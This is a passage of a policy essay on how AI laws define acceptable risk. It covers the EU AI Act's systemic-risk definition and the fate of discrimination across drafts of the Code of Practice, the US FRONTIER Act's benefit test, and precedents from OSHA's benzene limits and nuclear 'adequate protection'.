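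Whether a risk counts as systemic depends on how the words "specific to" are read. If a new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen and older models could not, the risk is clearly specific to the new model's capabilities. But suppose the model also ranks men's CVs above women's, as its weaker predecessors did. On a narrow reading this is not a systemic risk, because the bias does not come from a capability that only the most advanced models have. A wider reading can include it, because thousands of companies may build hiring tools on the model and spread its bias across Europe.

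The narrow reading fits the definition's opening words better, since "specific to" would otherwise add little. It also leaves a purpose for the reference to fundamental rights, because a new capability for mass manipulation could harm those rights. But Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, supports the wide reading. It includes "discriminatory content" among its examples and describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Reasonable lawyers could read the definition either way, and their reading would determine whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

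### How discrimination left the list

Under Article 56 of the Act, codes of practice help developers show they are complying, and should identify the types of systemic risk. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the groups working on systemic risk. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of national governments, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

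The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Developers "may" identify others, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The drafters asked for advice on what makes a risk systemic and on how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

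The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December 2024. It folded automated research into "loss of human oversight". It kept discrimination on the list of systemic risks but excluded intentional misuse and lawful free expression from that item. In a note in the draft, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. It reasoned that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every developer, including those that do not sign the voluntary Code, so its own guidelines might be a better place for the list.

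In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts adopted the narrow reading and moved discrimination to an optional list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European branch of a digital rights group, explains that developers were to select a risk from this list only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy and sexual abuse images |
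|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory | Privacy optional; abuse images an open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory, except for intentional misuse | Developers must consider them when looking for further risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | An example that developers must draw on when looking for further risks | Examples on the same terms |

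The drafters also argued that risks to rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to CDT's review of those laws, most of the Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, and a system built on a biased model may not count as high-risk. Even if it does, Article 9 covers only risks that the system's developer can reasonably reduce through design or information, and the developer usually cannot change a model that another company trained. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

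CDT also challenged the drafters on their own terms, citing research in which larger models processed African-American English better but could also show more prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence that some bias grows with capability. It doesn't quite satisfy the narrow reading, though, because a risk can grow with capability without being specific to the most capable models.

On 25 March the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. They wrote in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that making the treatment of rights optional "was never the intention" of the agreement. They called narrowing a legal text through a code of practice "dangerous, undemocratic". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators and the letter's first signatory, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed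 to the change. Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules* reported intense lobbying by large technology companies and criticism from Donald Trump.

Another argument for the draft was that it made compliance easy by adopting a framework many companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter signed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, replied that all but one of those companies' frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child abuse material. Silva and Oduro's later study of company frameworks found a similar gap.

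Other critics thought some of the compulsory risks should not have been included. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face objected that the draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency, and worried about its effect on smaller organisations. Restoring discrimination to the compulsory risks would therefore not have satisfied everyone.

### What the final Code requires

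The final safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* opens by repeating the purposes in Article 1, including the protection of rights. Its compulsory list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the American states' routes to catastrophe. Discrimination is not a separate item, although the entry on manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as race.

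Developers must also search for other systemic risks. They compile a list of candidates under five headings, one of which is fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, damage to the environment and sexual images made without consent. They then analyse the candidates and decide which are systemic. This requirement is stronger than an optional list because developers cannot skip rights.

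A developer can still remove some candidate risks after analysing them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, and the first is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. That a risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. A developer could therefore list biased hiring as a candidate, then remove it because weaker models are biased too. Biological weapons stay on the list whatever the analysis finds.

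Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's group monitoring the Act, welcomed the result. In CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they acknowledge the lobbying but credit the drafters with balancing the concerns of industry and civil society. The legislators' protest may have helped bring rights back into the process, though the published texts are not proof of this.

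In a statement released with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to declare that it would apply these duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the Code assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission follows their advice, it will confirm a reading of the definition that the Act's negotiators rejected.

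### Developers set their own limits

The Code also requires developers to write criteria for accepting or rejecting systemic risks. For each of the four compulsory risks, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It can use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable. The developer must explain how the tiers show whether a risk is acceptable, add a safety margin for errors in testing, and justify all of this in a document it gives to the AI Office.

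Under the Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and must add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead. But the Code does not set the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose two companies test whether their models can help a beginner with the steps of making a pathogen. One sets its limit at 20% of the steps and the other at 60%, and each subtracts a margin of 10 points. Without further safeguards, the first must stop a model that scores above 10%, while the second may release one that scores 45%. Both limits are measurable, and both companies can write a justification. The Code lets them express their risk estimates as probabilities or just as labels such as "moderate" and "critical", which would make the two companies' estimates hard to compare.

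The second draft came closer to a common standard. It called for tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, and in line with any AI Office guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. The corresponding measure in the final Code omits this. The AI Office can still reject a weak justification, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But it would then have to decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for that.

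### How the choice moved

The Code's history supports the critics' premises that a broad mandate leaves open which harms to address and that someone else must then decide. Legislators defined systemic risk in terms that mentioned rights but did not rank or measure the harms, and they left the list to the Code. Unelected experts then changed the status of discrimination between two drafts. Parliament did not vote on the change, and the people who had negotiated the law could respond only by letter.

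The experts' power was limited, however. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the Commission could have set common rules itself if the Code had come late or proved inadequate. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which Parliament can dismiss, so it is not independent in Tucker's sense. The drafting was also unusually open. Anyone could compare the second and third drafts to see how the treatment of discrimination had changed, whereas if a regulator quietly put fewer staff on bias, the public might not find out.

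The breadth of Article 1 does not fully explain the problem, because under the same broad purpose legislators also banned social scoring by name and listed hiring and welfare among the high-risk uses. They lost control over which harms the law covered only where they wrote a general definition without listing harms. A law with "AI safety" as its single objective would have the same problem if it contained nothing more specific, and a law with several purposes can avoid much of it by naming the harms.

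### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100. With so few people, the unit will have to choose which risks to examine first, and the Act gives it no order of priority.

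Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These early steps give little indication of how the Commission would respond to a developer that had removed discrimination from its list.

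Legislators have revised the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that Parliament adopted in June 2026. It eases some duties for smaller organisations and postpones the main requirements for most high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only bought time. By contrast, *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter from experts and rights groups, objected that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" the Commission had promised.

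The delay weakens one of the arguments for the third draft. The drafters said other parts of the Act would deal with risks to rights, but the most relevant part, the duties for high-risk systems, is now largely on hold. The Commission can already enforce the duties on systemic risk, while developers of hiring and benefits software do not yet have to meet Article 9. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to those developers.

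The Omnibus also extended the Act's restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The Code's drafters had struggled with both, and eventually listed them as examples for developers to consider. Less than a year after the final Code appeared, elected politicians made that decision themselves by naming both harms in the law, but they left large-scale discrimination by general-purpose models to the Code.

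## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

A legislature could name every harm it wants a regulator to prevent without deciding how much risk of those harms is acceptable. The EU's Code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers propose that level. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But applying that rule means deciding how much a life is worth and whose lives count, and the bill doesn't specify either.

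### Measuring risk and judging safety

William Lowrance gave an influential account of why facts alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. *Of acceptable risk* (1976), which came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences, defines a thing as safe if people judge its risks acceptable. Harold Davis spelled out the consequence that year in *Public safety*, an editorial for the American Institute of Physics's magazine. Scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk, but the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept it.

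Suppose engineers tell two towns below a dam that it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year. One town gets its water from the dam and wants to keep it, while the other gets nothing from it and wants the reservoir drained. Both towns accept the engineers' estimate, but they disagree about whether the dam is safe.

The benefit people get from a risk therefore matters as well as its size. Healy (1978), in *What is hazardous?*, argued that any risk needs a compensating benefit and that each group judges risk by its own standards. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, challenged the "de minimis" idea that a small enough risk needs no justification. Fischhoff also thought that anyone deciding whether a risk is acceptable should consider the views of everyone exposed to it, which would give the second town a say.

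Lowrance's division between measuring and judging is less tidy for AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that many developers now report a model's marginal risk, but measure it from different baselines. One company's baseline may be human performance, another's may be its own previous model, and a third may use a competitor's model. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every step looks small, but the total grows to

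1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times

the original risk. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The person who picks the baseline seems only to be measuring, but is also deciding in part how much risk to accept.

Lowrance's account gives good support to the critics' second premise, that choosing between conceptions of safety means choosing between values. It gives weaker support to their conclusion that a regulator should not make that choice, because "the public or its representatives" could include an official appointed by an elected president. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, a government agency rather than the industry sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

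### Three rules for accepting a risk

One way for regulators to turn a judgement about acceptable risk into a rule is to set a fixed ceiling on the probability of failure. US aviation guidance, for example, allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. Nuclear regulators use numerical limits too. A ceiling is easy to understand, but it ignores benefits, and it works best where engineers have long records of how parts fail. For AI, it isn't even obvious whether the ceiling should apply per year, per model or per conversation.

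A benefit test allows an activity if its benefits outweigh its risks, so it permits more risk from a useful activity than from a useless one. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis fits frontier AI poorly, because uncertainty is high and many possible harms are hard to value in money.

British safety law relies on a third rule, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes this as a requirement to keep reducing risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that in practice the disproportion has to be gross.

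The rules can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths a year. At $13 million per life, which is in the range US government departments use, the expected loss is $130 million a year.

| Rule | How it applies | Result |
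|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year | The chance of an accident is ten times too high | The developer must cut the risk tenfold, whatever that costs, or withdraw the model |
| Benefit test | $5 billion exceeds $130 million | The developer may go ahead and add no safeguards |
| ALARP | A $50 million safeguard would halve the risk and prevent 5 expected deaths, worth $65 million. A $1 billion safeguard would halve it again and prevent another 2.5, worth $32.5 million | The developer must add the $50 million safeguard but not the $1 billion one |

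Regulators can combine these rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe a version of ALARP in which some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, others are low enough to accept as they are, and the duty to reduce risk applies only to those in between. A law requiring a regulator to "ensure AI safety" doesn't specify which rule to use.

### What the FRONTIER Act compares

The FRONTIER Act uses the benefit test. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both (U.S. House of Representatives). The Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, calls this the benchmark for assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check the largest developers.

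The bill lets any kind of benefit count, but the only harm it weighs against those benefits is catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The comparison would therefore include the billions of dollars a model saved companies but not the benefit claims it wrongly refused.

The benefit test also compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a model that passes would do so with or without a further safeguard, however cheap. ALARP, by contrast, requires a developer to consider each further safeguard. An IVO must recommend corrective actions that are necessary to reach an acceptable level of risk, so it would have no duty to recommend a $1 million safeguard that halved the risk of a very profitable model that already passed the test. If a model's benefits outweighed its risk before any mitigation, "adequate" mitigation could mean none. Other parts of the bill soften this by requiring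 developers to explain how they incorporate widely accepted practices for reducing risk.

The bill also does not specify whether assessors should subtract the benefits people would get without the model. Suppose a new model would bring $200 billion of benefits, but customers could get $190 billion of that from a safer model already on sale. An assessor who counts all the benefits will enter $200 billion, while one who counts only what the new model adds will enter $10 billion, making the acceptable risk a twentieth as large.

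### Putting numbers into the test

The bill does not require anyone to express benefits and deaths in money, but an assessor has to compare them somehow. Take $200 billion as the benefit of a model and $13 million as the value of a life. If the assessor multiplies probability by magnitude, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe stays below

benefits ÷ (deaths × value of a life).

| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Value at $13 million each | Highest chance that passes |
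|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $130 billion | Passes even at certainty |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | About 1.5% |
| 8 billion | $104,000 trillion | About 2 in a million |

The model would pass even if it were certain to kill 10,000 people, because this method values those deaths at $130 billion, which is less than the $200 billion in benefits. The bill treats an incident that kills 51 people as a catastrophe, but the method values 51 deaths at $663 million, so the benefits would outweigh about 300 such incidents.

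Few assessors would approve a model that was sure to kill thousands. The bill lets them refuse, because it requires them to take probability and magnitude "into consideration" but not to multiply the two. They could treat deaths that are sure to happen as unacceptable, or give extra weight to large disasters. But they would then have to choose the weights themselves, and two careful assessors could easily choose different ones.

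Even people who agreed to multiply could get very different results. The table below changes one assumption at a time in the example of eight billion deaths.

| Change | Highest chance that passes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 520,000 |
| Value a life at $1.3 million, as officials in a poorer country might | 1 in 52,000 |
| Count only the deaths of 340 million Americans | 1 in 22,000 |
| Count only $50 billion of benefits, on the view that the other $150 billion is the developer's profit | 1 in 2.1 million |
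| Add 92 billion future people who would never be born | 1 in 6.5 million |

The strictest of these limits is about 300 times lower than the loosest, although all of them assume the same facts about the model. Counting future people makes an even bigger difference if the assessor expects humanity to last for millions of years. But an assessor could give those people almost no weight by discounting lives as economists discount money. At 3% a year, a death 500 years from now would count for less than a millionth of a death today.

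Multiplying probability by severity doesn't work if extinction counts as infinitely bad. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity in a risk assessment infinite. No finite benefit could outweigh that, so any model with some chance of causing extinction would fail the assessment. The paper suggests that ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") eases this problem, presumably because a developer can judge whether the next safeguard is worth its cost without first putting a value on human extinction.

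The result also depends on whether the assessor measures individual or societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* traces this distinction to Starr, an early writer on the question "How safe is safe enough?" Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. If a model had a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, the individual risk would be only 1 in a million. The expected loss would be 8,000 lives, or $104 billion, so the model would pass the benefit test. Yet many people who would accept a 1-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident would object to the same chance of everyone dying at once.

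Some anticipated benefits have no market price. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would ensure the United States "remains the global leader in AI". If an assessor counted national leadership as a benefit, it could outweigh almost any risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that governments never settled how much risk society would tolerate, and that arms-race logic has already filled the gap.

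### From Congress to the developer

Under the FRONTIER Act, several decision-makers would in turn help determine how much risk is acceptable. Congress would set the test, but it would not assign a value to a life, list the benefits or say how to treat future people.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would then have 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs. To license an applicant, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of mitigation. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a value for a life, but the bill does not require one.

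Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods in its plan. It would report at least every six months and give its "professional judgment" on whether a developer's corrective actions are adequate. If the Under Secretary's rules did not set the valuations, the IVO would have to choose them.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must hire an IVO. Because each developer hires its own IVO, it could look for one whose methods suit it. Suppose one licensed IVO counts only present Americans and another counts everyone alive and 92 billion future people. Both might do honest work, but a developer with a risky model would prefer the first, which counts fewer potential victims. Rules on conflicts of interest would not remove this problem, since it can arise even when neither IVO has a financial interest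 in the result.

The bill gives IVOs some reason not to be lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to have reached an acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the fault and the developer failed to correct it. But the Under Secretary would also have to choose valuations to judge whether a model had reached that level. Victims could rarely challenge the IVO's judgement in court, because a licensed IVO is immune from suits over catastrophes unless its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

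The bill sets no express penalty for failing the benefit test. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding information or not responding to a report, and the Under Secretary's rules could make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances. But the bill gives the power to suspend a model to the Secretary of Commerce, who must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending, without reference to benefits.

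The two standards could therefore conflict. A model with $200 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of killing a million people has an expected loss of

0.01 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $130 billion,

so an IVO could pass it. The Secretary might still decide that a 1% chance of a million deaths is an imminent catastrophic risk and suspend it. In that case the Secretary, who serves an elected president, would have overruled a private body's view of acceptable risk. Neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary is independent in Tucker's sense, so the critics' worry about insulated officials applies less to them than to the IVOs, which voters could influence only through the licensing rules.

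The bill is some way from becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Two earlier state proposals relied on courts instead of assessors. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. American courts often judge reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the chance and size of the harm it would have prevented. A developer that skipped a $1 million safeguard against a serious risk would have risked breaching that standard even if its model brought enormous benefits. In this respect the duty is closer to ALARP than to the FRONTIER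 Act's test.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further by barring developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that had met a duty of care would still have had to hold back a model that posed such a risk. The act gave no figure for "unreasonable", so the developer would have first judged whether the risk was acceptable, and a court might have disagreed if the attorney general sued.

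Judges have long experience deciding what is reasonable, but none with frontier models, and negligence cases usually come after somebody has been hurt. If a court first defined "unreasonable" after a catastrophe, its ruling would come too late for the victims. Still, the word gave outsiders a standard to hold developers to. When New York's legislators deleted the ban on unreasonable risk, they left the law without any limit on how much catastrophic risk a developer could impose.

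### Thresholds that developers choose

Like the three state laws, the FRONTIER Act would let companies too small to need an IVO choose and publish their own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements written by the Under Secretary. The thresholds developers have published so far describe different things in different terms.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares what three leading developers had published about cyberattacks by July 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for them. Anthropic had said in an earlier version that the right threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in the new one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to a model that gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's April 2025 framework depends on what a model can do. Its "High" level covers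 a model that removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets.

Neither Google DeepMind's wording nor OpenAI's includes a number. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because the first measures ability and the second measures harm. A reader of both documents could not tell which company accepts more risk.

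*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework, which sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. This is a form of marginal risk. If three companies release models that give equally good help with a weapon, none uniquely enables it, and each company could conclude that its own model is within the limit.

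Developers have a practical reason to set thresholds for capabilities. They can test in a laboratory whether a model finds software flaws, but not how many criminals will use it or how well the victims will defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues accept that capability can stand in for risk, but object that it mainly shows that harm is possible and gives little evidence of how likely it is. They also doubt that capability thresholds suit risks such as discrimination, which performance tests may not reveal. Companies also disagree about what a threshold is for. Some treat crossing it as a reason to withhold the model or stop development, while others respond with stronger safeguards.

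### Proposals for intolerable risk

Governments have started to ask for firmer limits. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares such limits with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks outright. It also describes a later campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone finds unacceptable. A treaty can ban landmines by describing them, but an AI model that helps one person design a vaccine may help another design a weapon. A red line for AI therefore usually has to specify a degree of help or a probability, so someone still has to choose a number.

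*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that researchers and civil society evaluate how severe the harms are, and that government regulators explicitly set the levels of harm society will accept. This follows Lowrance's division but gives the value choice to regulators, which is what critics of a broad safety mandate object to. The paper also usefully proposes that, for any threshold, several evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The FRONTIER Act's test would probably not meet this standard unless the Under Secretary fixed the valuations first.

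Anterola and colleagues show how a common threshold might work. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model.

Some invented figures show the method. Say that criminals make 100,000 ransomware attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The yearly harm is

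100,000 × 0.01 × $2 million = $2 billion.

With a new model, they make 150,000 attempts and 1.2% succeed:

150,000 × 0.012 × $2 million = $3.6 billion.

The model adds $1.6 billion of harm a year if anyone can use it through the developer's servers. If the developer also lets people download and modify it, the harm might rise by half, to $2.4 billion. If only vetted customers can use it, the harm might fall by four-fifths, to $320 million.

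A ceiling of $1 billion a year would then allow the model only for vetted customers, but the calculation does not determine what the ceiling should be. Anterola and colleagues take $1 billion as one benchmark from California's definition of catastrophic risk. They note that the law's figure applies to property damage from a single incident, while their calculation gives a yearly total. Legislators chose the figure to decide which risks developers must manage, not how much extra cybercrime a year would be acceptable.

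### How far the probabilities are in doubt

Every rule that uses probabilities needs someone to estimate them, and the estimates for AI vary a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%.

The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, but both give the same answer in the earlier example. Even if the risk were spread evenly over 100 models, each model's share would be 3 in 10,000 on the specialists' figure and about 1 in 26,000 on the superforecasters'. Both are far above the limit of 1 in 520,000, so the model would fail. Some people think the danger is as remote as 1 in 10 million, and on that estimate the model would pass. The forecasts are several years old, and a single model's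 share could be much larger or smaller than a hundredth.

Forecasters have little to check such figures against. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with disasters for which scientists have models that make statistical predictions. With AI, it is hard even to list the plausible routes to an extreme event, or to say what a biological weapon designed with its help would look like.

Estimates are very uncertain even for harms that happen every day. Anterola and colleagues estimate the world's losses from cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. An IVO applying the benefit test to biological risk would therefore have to use judgement where evidence is missing, and outsiders could not easily separate its view of the facts from its view of what is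 tolerable.

### Whether a stated rule is enough

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that an imperfect rule is much better than none. If the law required only that an agency ensure AI safety, one agency head could forbid a model because they considered any chance of mass death intolerable, and the next could allow it because nobody had proved the danger. Both could say they were following the law. A benefit test would require the first to explain why the benefits are not worth the risk, and the second to explain why the risk is small enough.

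American courts could enforce some of this, because they can strike down rules that are arbitrary or contrary to the statute. If the licensing rules required IVOs to ignore benefits, or to ignore unlikely disasters however large, a developer or another affected party could argue that the rules contradicted the definition. The Under Secretary would also have to publish draft rules and take public comments, which would give people exposed to the risk some chance to be heard, as Fischhoff wanted.

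Judges would be less useful on the choices that most affect the result. A court that asks whether an official acted reasonably would probably accept valuing a life at either $13 million or $10 million, as long as the official explained the figure. Judges might decide for themselves what "benefits" means, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Judges, who are even less accountable to voters than the Under Secretary, would then decide whether a developer's profits count.

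Courts can also review the Secretary's final orders to suspend a model, but those orders do not depend on the benefit test. An IVO's opinion that a model has passed is a private body's professional judgement, and the bill provides no appeal against it. The bill allows the Under Secretary either to write the valuations into regulations, where the public and the courts could challenge them, or to leave them in each IVO's plan. The value of having a stated rule therefore depends heavily on which option the Under Secretary chooses.

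## How other regulators have worked with a one-word objective

The FRONTIER Act would leave officials and private assessors to turn a benefit test into figures. Other regulators have started with even less guidance. Their laws required "safe" workplaces, "adequate protection" from reactors or "price stability", and someone eventually set a number for most of these phrases. A contested word can therefore serve as a mandate. But some of the numbers took decades to set, and unelected people chose most of them, usually with records of deaths or prices to check their choices against.

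### What makes a workplace "safe"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Secretary of Labor set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", but it does not define "safe". For toxic substances, it requires standards to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

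In 1978 the Secretary's agency, OSHA, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Researchers had shown that high exposures cause leukaemia, but had little evidence about exposures at or below 10 parts per million. OSHA did not try to estimate the risk at those levels. Its policy was to presume that carcinogens have no safe level, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million of investment and then $34 million a year, and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

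In 1980, the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's benzene limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which was a plurality because only four of the five justices who voted against OSHA joined even its main parts. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. The Secretary of Labor could therefore act only against a "significant" risk.

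Stevens found support in the act's history. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked what employers were supposed to do about mosquitoes in Florida, and Congress changed "any" to "material". Stevens also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own theory. It had applied the limit of 1 part per million to every industry, although some unions thought that certain industries could meet a much lower one.

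Stevens gave two numbers to explain "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well call that significant. The two figures are a million-fold apart, and the benzene dispute fell between them. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is

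(2 ÷ 6) × 45 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 2,000.

Stevens let OSHA make the initial decision on where in that range to draw the line. The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could err on the side of protection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. But it had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed.

The justices disagreed about who should make the underlying choice. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the Secretary should make a policy judgement about which risks are significant. Justice Lewis Powell wanted the Secretary to compare costs with benefits as well. Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress had improperly handed over its own choice of whether to disregard possible future deaths because preventing them costs too much. His opinion is very close to the critics' case against an AI safety mandate, but no other justice joined it. Justice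 Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of ignoring the act's plain meaning and said the democratic process should correct unwise laws.

A year later, in 1981, OSHA successfully defended its cotton dust limits in the Supreme Court. Its lawyers argued that Congress had already balanced costs against benefits when it told the agency to go as far as was feasible. The earlier plurality's reading of "safe" as free of significant risk thus determined when OSHA could act, and the word "feasible" determined how far it could go.

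OSHA then estimated the risk from benzene and in 1987 again set the limit at 1 part per million. It has since generally treated a 1-in-1,000 risk over a working life as significant, so a figure that a judge had used as an illustration became a working rule 17 years after the act. The significant-risk test also prevented some regulation. According to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary left cottonseed mills out of the dust limits because there was too little evidence of a significant risk, although medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health.

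### "Adequate protection" from reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress left the phrase undefined and expected technical experts to give it meaning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, has applied the standard since 1974, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts its attempts to put numbers on safety. For two decades, experts could not calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was, so they relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection until a government study supplied a method in 1975.

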